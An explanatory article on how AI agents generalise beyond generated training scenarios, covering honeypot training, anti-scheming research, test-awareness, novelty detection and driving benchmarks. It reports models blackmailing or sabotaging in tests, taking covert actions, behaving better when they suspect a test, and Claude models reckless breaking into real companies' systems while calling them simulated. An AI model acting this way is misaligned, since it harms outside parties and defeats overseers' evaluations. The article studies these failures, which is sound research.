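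The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the agent on dilemmas like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept transcripts in which the agent avoided the harmful choice. The table gives the share of harmful choices by Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of training, averaged over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

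| Training material | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, agent resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, agent resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, given that the model had seen thousands of examples of the right decision in nearly the same situation. For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted them before training. The agent made the same decisions as before but now explained them, and the explanations accounted for most of the difference.

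Even so, training on the dilemmas didn't improve the model's results on separate audits, in which an automated auditor tries many other kinds of situation. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have seen a problem almost disappear. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes the warning sign and leaves much of the problem in place. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, trained on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

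The advice in the last row is less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, without using tools. To make this material, Claude worked through Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. For each part, it invented a person with a difficult problem, drafted a reply, and rewrote the reply to fit that part more closely. The model trained on this advice matched the best result on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth of the data and had the best overall score on the audit.

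Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely lower than with no training. Unfamiliar scenarios alone would therefore have helped very little, and the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning in the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on made-up stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than an awkward conversation. In one experiment, the documents and stories together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried a simpler change, adding descriptions of tools to training conversations in which the tools were of no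 use, and the model then improved faster on the honeypots.

Practice on similar dilemmas is close to degree 1. The other methods reach degree 2 on the honeypots and arguably degree 3 on the audits, though Claude wrote the training material and Anthropic built the audits, so the two may share blind spots. None of these tests took place in real life.

### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

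Thousands of examples of an agent refusing to blackmail somebody fit many rules. An agent trained on them might learn to respect people, to obey company policy, or to be careful with emails about affairs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models given identical training in good conduct developed different values because they had first been trained on documents that set out different principles.

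Anthropic's researchers still regarded the problem as unsolved in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training (training in good conduct) "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

However, some evidence suggests that training a model to do better on a test can also improve its behavior outside that test, at least for failures that several benchmarks measure in different ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in audits with long conversations, and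 on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues put unusual emphasis on unfamiliar tests. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They treated these as a stand-in for scheming, in which an AI hides that it is pursuing its own goals. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall written principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting.

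They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios and included more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These are large reductions at degree 2 or 3, although some serious cases remained. As in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the models had learned reasons as well as actions.

The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't.

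A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and let m_r and m_u be its rates of misbehaviour in tests it does and doesn't recognise. The measured rate is

m = a · m_r + (1 − a) · m_u.

If a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.05 × 8%, or 0.4%. Its rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, is 8%. These figures are invented and show only that a measured rate of 0.4% is compatible with a real rate twenty times higher.

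Later work makes this worry more pressing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya reporting that models reason about which behaviour the likely grading system would score best. It also cites Greenblatt and Pan, who argued in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests seriously undermined its good results, and that training on such tests seemed to be the cause. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that had practised on dilemmas resembling the honeypots.

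Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the system revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Researchers who count only the suspicions a model writes down will therefore underestimate how often it suspects a test.

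This problem takes a different form in driverless cars. A driving policy may pick up on the peculiarities of simulated images, but its training data presumably doesn't include text about driving tests, whereas a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about AI evaluations.

### When the simulation was real

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises that the same partner had built. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

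After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had first thought that they simply believed what they were told. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The same model was much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed it individual pieces of the evidence without the task history. When they replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

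A mistaken belief in a simulation can account for only part of what happened, because the other models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped once it noticed its mistake, though in most replays it didn't stop. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated.

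Anthropic doesn't attribute the incidents to any single cause in training, but it hypothesises that because many of its training environments are simulations, the models may lean towards assuming they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that the website or app was fake. Many of these episodes involved broken tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But such behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding it consistently.

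Anthropic had early versions of training environments in which a legitimate obstacle blocked the task and the agent earned a reward only by accepting failure. It removed them from Mythos 5's final training, partly for fear that they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct. In a later experiment, more training of this sort reduced biased reasoning in simulated tests. Ordinary pipelines for tool use tend to discard such impossible tasks, as SynthAPI's solver does.

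These incidents may be the clearest case of degree 5 among language-model agents. Anthropic had never tested agents on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its limits. It has since added such tests, so the next such case will be at degree 4. Incidents this severe were also very rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others.

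In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what the figures imply for real systems. A simulated test can't easily measure what an agent does when it is convinced that its surroundings are real.

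### Twenty policies in one model

A model can behave well in training and differently elsewhere without scheming. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built small language models that do this, to show how training could cause it.

The researchers treat a model as a mixture of N fixed policies, following policy i with probability w_i on each question. In this account, reinforcement learning changes only the probabilities. In their main experiment, each easy multiple-choice question carries one of six labels, A to F, unrelated to its content. Each policy answers questions carrying any of three labels and refuses the rest. There are 20 ways to choose three labels from six, so there are 20 policies. The researchers first trained the model to imitate all of them.

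Then they applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, D and F. Only one policy answers all three, and its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose to about 60% on A, D and F but fell to zero on B, C and E, even though those questions were of the same kind and the model was capable of answering them. The training scores improved steadily and did not reveal this failure.

The mathematics shows what happens when several policies do equally well in training. Let r_i be the average training reward of policy i, and R̄ the average over the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues write w_i as e^{η_i} divided by the sum of all such terms, and training adjusts the numbers η_i to increase R̄. This gives

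dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄),

so policies that score below average lose out. If policies i and j share the highest reward r*, then

d/dt log(w_i/w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄).

The right-hand side is positive whenever w_i is larger than w_j and some policies in the mixture still score less than r*. The policy that started out more common therefore pulls further ahead, even though both earn the same reward.

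If a developer had trained the model only on A and D, four policies that answer both labels would have identical training scores, though they differ in whether they also answer B, C, E or F. Which policy the developer got would depend on how common each was before training, and only a test outside A and D, perhaps one written after training ended, would reveal it. Li and colleagues' two models are a more natural example, since the text each was trained on earlier determined which values it learned from identical later training.

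Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their construction is artificial: they put the 20 policies into the model themselves and marked each type of question with an explicit label. A simpler two-policy version worked in a 27-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows that a model can improve on every scenario its developer generates while getting worse at others that need the same skills, but no experiment of this kind can establish how often ordinary training produces such mixtures of policies.

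Frequent retraining on recent cases did not help with later ones in another test by Barzdukas and colleagues, which replaced the letters with years. Each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 corrected the answers for that year, and further training on 2026 did the same for 2026, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

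## What can an agent do in a situation that nobody generated?

An agent may still meet situations that no generator has produced, however often its developer retrains it. Better generators make such situations less common, but the agent's actions in them determine how often it fails there. The agent in the earlier coverage example fails in 0.1% of covered situations and in 20% of the uncovered 1%. Cutting that 20% to 5% would halve its total failure rate, from about 0.30% to 0.15%, without any new scenarios. The agent might manage this by working out the new rules as it goes along, or by noticing that something is odd and acting cautiously. If it gets through the situation, it can also learn from the experience.

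### Working out the rules on the spot

A policy with memory can adapt without any change to its network. Suppose a simulator picks a new friction for a cube in every episode and doesn't reveal it to the policy. A policy without memory has to use one grip that works tolerably on every cube, while one with memory can nudge the cube and adjust its grip based on whether the cube slides. Reinforcement learning favours adapting because it earns more reward.

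In the notation used above, ξ is the hidden setting of the simulator and p is the distribution it comes from. After a history h of actions and results, an ideal agent's belief about the setting would be proportional to

p(ξ) · P(h | ξ),

the probability of the setting before the episode times the probability of the results under that setting. Say half the training cubes are slippery and slide 80% of the time when nudged, while the other half are rough and slide 30% of the time. After three slides in a row, the odds are 0.8³ to 0.3³, or 0.512 to 0.027, so the agent can be 95% sure that the cube is slippery. A trained network doesn't calculate this explicitly, but training pushes its behaviour in the same direction.

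If p(ξ) is zero, no amount of evidence can raise the agent's belief in ξ above zero, so the coverage problem returns. An ideal agent that picks up an oiled cube, more slippery than any in training, would conclude that it is holding the slipperiest kind it knows, which may be close enough. A cube with glue on one face resembles none of the training cubes, so the agent would settle on whichever known kind fit least badly.

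The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its policy had memory and trained entirely in simulation. Whenever the policy coped with the current range of sizes, friction and other settings, a program widened the range. The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded it with a stuffed giraffe. The hand still managed most of its moves, though not as well as usual. This comes close to degree 5 because the simulator had never included these disturbances, although the researchers had, in a sense, listed them by choosing them for the test.

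The disturbances were also partly new mixtures of familiar effects. A glove changes friction and a tied finger restricts movement, and the simulator had varied quantities like these. The hand's task stayed the same under every disturbance. Even without disturbances, the hand solved only about 20% of the hardest scrambles.

A newer system can recover from a slip without working out its cause. The robot hand in *FINGR* (2026) checks the cube after a sequence of turns, straightens the layers if necessary, and plans again from whatever state it observes. This works as long as the cameras can still read the coded markers on the cube.

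DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had to discover rules as well as physical quantities. It trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates 3D worlds, games and other players. Each task could have its own rules about objects, such as two objects vanishing on contact and a third appearing. As *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) explains, the world reset between attempts at a task but AdA's memory did not, so it could experiment on its first attempt and use what it found on the next. AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. Those tasks used the same kinds of rule as the training tasks, so this is degree 2 at most.

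### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of games that people designed to be unfamiliar. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people needed on their first try, and 100% means that the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

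Leading models did very badly at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By July, the best verified score on the partly hidden test set was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table gives the scores that Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

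| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep notes, and the provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% score to the harness. The model probably mattered a great deal too, since the best verified score without the adapter rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September.

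Memory helps, as it did for AdA. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With them on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Some of the successful agents write down their hypotheses. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that tests its ideas about a game a few actions at a time. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and its network doesn't train on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor with no internet access. In Zeng and colleagues' system, a model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against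 everything that has happened so far, and plans its moves inside it. In effect, the agent builds a small simulator after meeting the situation, so it has to simulate only that one game. The system scored 99% on the public games, although it replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

These are the best results so far for agents facing rules they haven't rehearsed. They fall between degrees 2 and 3, depending on how much a developer practised on the public games, which came from the same organisation as the hidden ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but said the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

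The games are also turn-based, and a bad move only reduces efficiency. A car can't safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because it finished games in fewer actions. More reasoning can evidently replace some trial and error, which would be valuable where trial and error is dangerous.

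### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

An agent that can't work out the new rules may at least notice that the old ones don't apply. Developers use disagreement between separately trained networks to discourage guesswork in training, and it can also serve as a warning on the road. Suppose five networks predict a car's speed, in metres per second, one second after it starts braking. On a wet road they predict 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2. On a street full of molasses they predict 4, 9, 11, 6 and 10. The standard deviation of the predictions, which measures their spread, is 0.14 on the wet road and 2.6 in the molasses.

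The developer still has to decide how much disagreement should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from data.

1. Collect 99 ordinary situations that the networks didn't train on, and measure the disagreement in each.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.6.
3. Raise an alarm whenever the disagreement in a new situation exceeds 0.6.

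If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99, its disagreement is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance of an alarm is at most 5%. For n situations and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the disagreement with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The limit on false alarms holds even if the networks are poor. In this example, the molasses sets off the alarm and the wet road does not.

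The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to how many strange situations the detector catches. It is also far too high for a car, since one check per mile would produce a false alarm about every 20 miles. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 miles takes at least 9,999 ordinary miles of calibration data, which a fleet can easily supply. Even then, if strange situations occur once every 100,000 miles and the detector catches 90% of them, the car would average ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones over that distance, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

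This method is attractive because calibration needs only ordinary driving and no list of oddities. But developers tend to need such a list anyway when they choose between detectors, because they have to test them on strange situations, and a generator is the easiest place to get those. Suppose the generator supplies 1,000 oddities, of which 950 look strange, like an elephant, and 50 look normal but behave strangely. A detector that flags 98% of the first kind and 10% of the second catches 93.6% of the whole set. If real oddities are split evenly between the two kinds, it catches only 54%. It would probably miss a police traffic break, in which ordinary cars weave across an ordinary road.

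Raising the detector's sensitivity until it catches 99% of the generated oddities wouldn't reveal the problem, because most of the test set would still be elephants. Checking for disagreement also misses any mistake that all five networks share, such as predicting that floods do no damage.

### A catalogue of surprises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme on unfamiliar situations called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023) gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams built agents that had to detect, characterise and adjust to novelties, while other teams built the generators that produced them. Because of this split, the programme's design includes a held-out generator test, at degree 3.

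*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists a working group's eight levels of novelty. The table pairs each level with an imagined example from the road.

| Level | What is new | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing with no will of its own | A sofa floating down the street |
| Agents | A thing that acts by choice | An elephant |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | Police cars weaving across all lanes |
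| Relations | How things are arranged | A truck parked across a roundabout |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Two cars joined by a long tow rope |
| Rules, or environments | What applies everywhere | A country that switches to driving on the left |
| Goals | What another agent wants | A driver who is trying to cause a crash |
| Events | A series of changes that nobody chose | A burst tank of molasses |

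A developer could use the levels to check which kinds of novelty a set of test cases covers. Nearly all of the 950 strange-looking cases above would fall under objects and agents, leaving the other six levels almost untested. The working group's hierarchy may not include every kind of novelty, though, and some novelties fit more than one level.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) formally defined the levels in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. They distinguish changes in how the world behaves, such as brakes that respond late, from changes in which scenarios the generator draws, such as floods becoming ten times as common. By that standard, the tabletop robot experiments mostly changed the scenarios rather than how the world behaves.

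Molineaux and colleagues also define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what an agent has experienced. An elephant on the road then counts as the same novelty for every car, so a tester can use it to compare cars. But a car that has practised on generated elephants is better prepared than one that hasn't, and only a definition based on the agent's experience accounts for this difference.

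### Stopping, slowing down or asking for help

An agent that notices something odd needs a fallback that doesn't depend on understanding the situation. A robot arm at a table can usually stop, but stopping may be the most dangerous choice for a car.

Imagine a driver who comes round a bend and sees a stopped car 60 metres ahead. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the driver needs a distance of

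d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. If t is 1.5 seconds and a is 7 metres per second squared, this is about 26 metres at 25 mph and 104 metres at 65 mph. The driver stops easily on a city street and hits the car on a freeway, unless there is room to swerve.

Pulling over is often better, but it can also cause serious harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor bump, but the software had misclassified the collision. An agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of its situation to choose a fallback. A car on a railway crossing should keep going. A language-model agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

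Slowing down is a common compromise. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three quarters and gives it more time to work out what is happening. Slowing down also causes so little disruption that the car can use a detector whose alarms are mostly false, whereas stopping on the freeway at every alarm would be dangerous. But slowing down doesn't always help, as the car in the San Antonio flood showed.

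An agent can ask a person, who may have knowledge that the agent and its generator lack, but asking takes time. At 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it has to get somewhere safe before it can wait for an answer. Many cars may also need help at the same time. If one car in 1,000 needs help at any moment, a fleet of 4,488 keeps four or five people busy. If a storm leaves 20% of the fleet needing help at once, that is about 900 cars. Waymo experienced some of this in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and some of its cars stalled at intersections.

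Agents also need practice in giving up or asking, which the tool-use pipelines that discard impossible tasks don't provide.

### Learning from the first encounter

An agent can learn a lot by practising after it meets something new, as SIMA 2 did in the game ASKA. The SIMA Team chose a fixed set of tasks in the game, such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter and opening a workshop's menu. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, with Gemini scoring its attempts as in the Genie 3 worlds, it passed Gemini's success threshold on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

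In a further experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks and focused on what the agent did badly, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. With a person telling it what to do next, the resulting agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2.

Gemini's scores both trained the agent and measured its success on the fixed tasks, so some of the improvement may be the agent learning to do what Gemini rates highly. By the end, the agent had also practised the test tasks, and ASKA was no longer unfamiliar to it. People learn much faster. Players new to ASKA succeeded in about 32% of first attempts on a sample of 25 tasks, but the SIMA Team found it hard to measure beginners because they picked up the game's mechanics within two or three tasks.

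New training can also damage old skills. After its original training on games, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the underlying Gemini model on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test, in relative terms.

Cars must learn from far fewer failures than an agent in a game. If a fleet meets a new hazard twice a month and an update takes three months, its cars will meet the hazard about six times before the update arrives, unless the company keeps them away from it. The update can then protect thousands of cars using what a few encountered. This works well for hazards that recur, such as floods, but helps much less with one-off events such as Boston's molasses, unless the lesson also applies to something like spilled oil or wet concrete.

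## How can one test for robustness to situations the generator did not write?

A developer usually tests an agent by setting aside some generated scenarios before training and running the finished agent on them. This catches an agent that has memorised its training scenarios. It can't reveal what the generator leaves out, because a random split gives the training and test sets the same gaps. If the generator never produces a police traffic break, for example, neither set will contain one.

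The usual test, which takes its scenarios from the generator used in training, can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose a world model generates realistic-looking floods that never damage a car. Policy A has learned to drive through them, and policy B stops at the water's edge. In the test, policy A always reaches its destination and policy B never does, so the developer releases policy A. Testing on more scenarios from the same model would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

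Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) observe in *Fail2Drive* that driving benchmarks built on the CARLA simulator typically reuse training scenarios at test time, so a good score may reflect memorization.

### Six steps towards a better test

1. Freeze the policy, along with everything around it that affects its behaviour, and write down what will count as a failure.
2. Test it at each degree of novelty and report each result separately.
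3. Keep whole categories, and at least one whole generator, out of training.
4. Replay real incidents that happened after the training data were collected.
5. Once training has ended, ask people who haven't seen the generator to write new cases.
6. Run the same tests on a policy trained at equal cost without generated edge cases.

Freezing the agent matters because a developer who fixes each failure and then retests soon turns the test set into training data. The freeze has to cover the harness as well as the network, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness. The results also apply only to the version tested. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so testing the previous version would not have revealed it.

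### New categories and new generators

Gerstenecker and colleagues followed the third step for categories. They built 17 classes of scenario that standard CARLA lacks, such as animals crossing the road and trucks or hay bales blocking every lane. They paired each of 100 new routes with an ordinary route in the same place with the same traffic, then ran seven existing driving models on both. Because only the scenario changes within a pair, a drop in success measures the effect of that change. The table gives success rates for the four strongest models and for a hand-programmed driver.

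| Driver | Ordinary routes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Hand-programmed driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Success fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms across all seven models. The hand-programmed driver reads exact positions from the simulator, and the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its score shows only that the routes were passable.

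The four strongest models had the most trouble when they needed a new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In those scenarios, a score that combines success with driving quality fell by 53.6%. Perception errors can't explain all of this drop, because PlanT 2.0 gets the exact position of every object from the simulator and its score on blocked roads still fell by 69.5%. These are degree 2 results, because CARLA still supplies the physics.

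Pairing also stops a tester from blaming novelty for a weakness that appears in familiar situations too. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a test that paired each CARLA scene containing an obstacle with a matching scene without one. The driving model's planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of scenes at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. A tester who tried only the new sites might have reported a failure to generalise, although the model failed almost as often at the familiar ones.

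Choi and colleagues' tests on objects from two other sources are a good example of how to check for gaps in a whole generator. A second generator helps only if its gaps differ from those of the first. Two video models trained on much the same internet footage may both show floods as harmless, so a physics engine is probably a better check on a video model than another video model.

### Real incidents and cases written by outsiders

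Real incidents test the agent on situations no generator selected. But a closed-loop test has to rebuild the scene in a simulator, which brings back some of the doubts about fidelity. The second experiment in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* used 24 such reconstructions. Adding a hazard raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision with the hazard added. Replaying the unedited scenes produced no comparable rise, which rules out chance variation between runs as the cause.

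An incident log also contains only what a person noticed or a system detected, so a car that drives between two cones and out again unharmed may never appear in it.

Cases written by outsiders come closest to degree 5. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used separate teams. This matters because people who know a generator tend to think of things it can render. Outsiders have blind spots too, and if asked for strange road hazards, many will probably suggest the same ones, such as an elephant. Accident reports from railways, farms and warehouses would supply cases that nobody had to imagine.

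Each case works properly only once, since it then joins the developer's list of known types.

### A comparison policy at equal cost

A good score on all these tests wouldn't show that the generated edge cases caused it. Showing that requires a comparison with a second policy trained without them. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its generator starts from front-camera video of real rare events and fills in the views that a car's other cameras would have recorded, so that a driving policy that uses several cameras can learn from them. The researchers tested policies on 53 long-tail events in a closed-loop simulator, with the following results.

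| Additional training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

Randomly chosen drives account for 85% of the improvement in the driving score between the first and third rows, but a reader who compared only those two rows would credit all of it to the generated data. The generated views may have helped to remove the remaining collisions, although the policy in the third row may also have trained on more data than the one in the second.

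Adding rare events from Waymo's data then improved the policy's scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but raised its collision rate at complex intersections from zero to 12.5%. An average over all events would partly hide this increase.

The policy trained on generated cases and the comparison policy should get the same real data, computing power and money. If building the generator cost as much as another year of driving, the comparison policy should also get the data from that extra year.

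Both policies should face the same cases, because only the cases where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose that, of 1,000 incidents, only the comparison policy fails on 40 and only the policy trained on edge cases fails on 20. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time.

### Waymo's long-tail test set

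Few developers have their own collection of rare incidents, so public test sets matter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the most prominent one for driving, a set of 4,021 real 20-second segments of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. To find such segments in one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The 11 categories include roadworks, special vehicles such as ambulances, and foreign objects, a category that also covers animals and flooded roads.

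Developers can use 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation. Waymo keeps the outcomes of the other 1,505 hidden, and some cities appear only in those segments. For each hidden segment, a model receives 12 seconds of video from eight cameras and plans a path for the next five seconds. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, each participant may submit six times every 30 days, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden set by trial and error.

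Human raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model's plan earns the rating s of a path that it stays close to, and less as it moves away. If d is the plan's distance from the path, divided by the distance allowed, the score is

s · 0.1^{max(d − 1, 0)},

with a minimum of 4. The final rater feedback score, or RFS, averages the results at three and five seconds. At speeds of 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or more, the five-second allowance is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. A plan 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has d = 1.2 and scores 6.3.

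The lengthwise allowance is generous for some hazards. At these speeds, a plan can get full marks even if it stops seven metres past the rater's stopping point and those seven metres are under water.

The model Poutine scored 7.986, the best 2025 result that Xu and colleagues discuss. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135, ahead of the next best published method at 8.079. A month later, *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.272 on the public validation set and 8.005 on the hidden set. The lower hidden score may partly reflect tuning to the public scenes, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the hidden one averages 11 categories and the public one only ten.

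These are degree 4 results, since the categories are known and the training set contains examples of them. They are also weak evidence about the effect of generated edge cases, because the leaderboard compares finished systems that differ in many other ways. The test makes the hazard easier to notice than it would be on the road. The raters chose moments when the recording car had already begun to react, and the model receives that car's recent motion, so the braking may signal that something is wrong.

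A plan can have a high RFS and still be dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether planned paths in 151 of the validation scenes added threats that the expert driver's path avoided. Their version of Poutine added at least one in 65% of scenes, and another leading planner, RAP, did so in 51%. Even in the highest of ten RFS bands, 40% of scenes had an added threat. These figures aren't crash rates, because the annotators counted plausible future risks as well as imminent collisions. The annotators who were researchers agreed on about 79% of scenes.

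Sun and colleagues also compared the scenes that each planner handled badly. The worst tenth of scenes by RFS overlapped by only 25% between Poutine and RAP, while the scenes with added threats overlapped by 73%. This suggests that a low RFS often reflects noise in the scoring or a quirk of one planner rather than a scene that is hard for planners in general.

### How well simulated tests predict real ones

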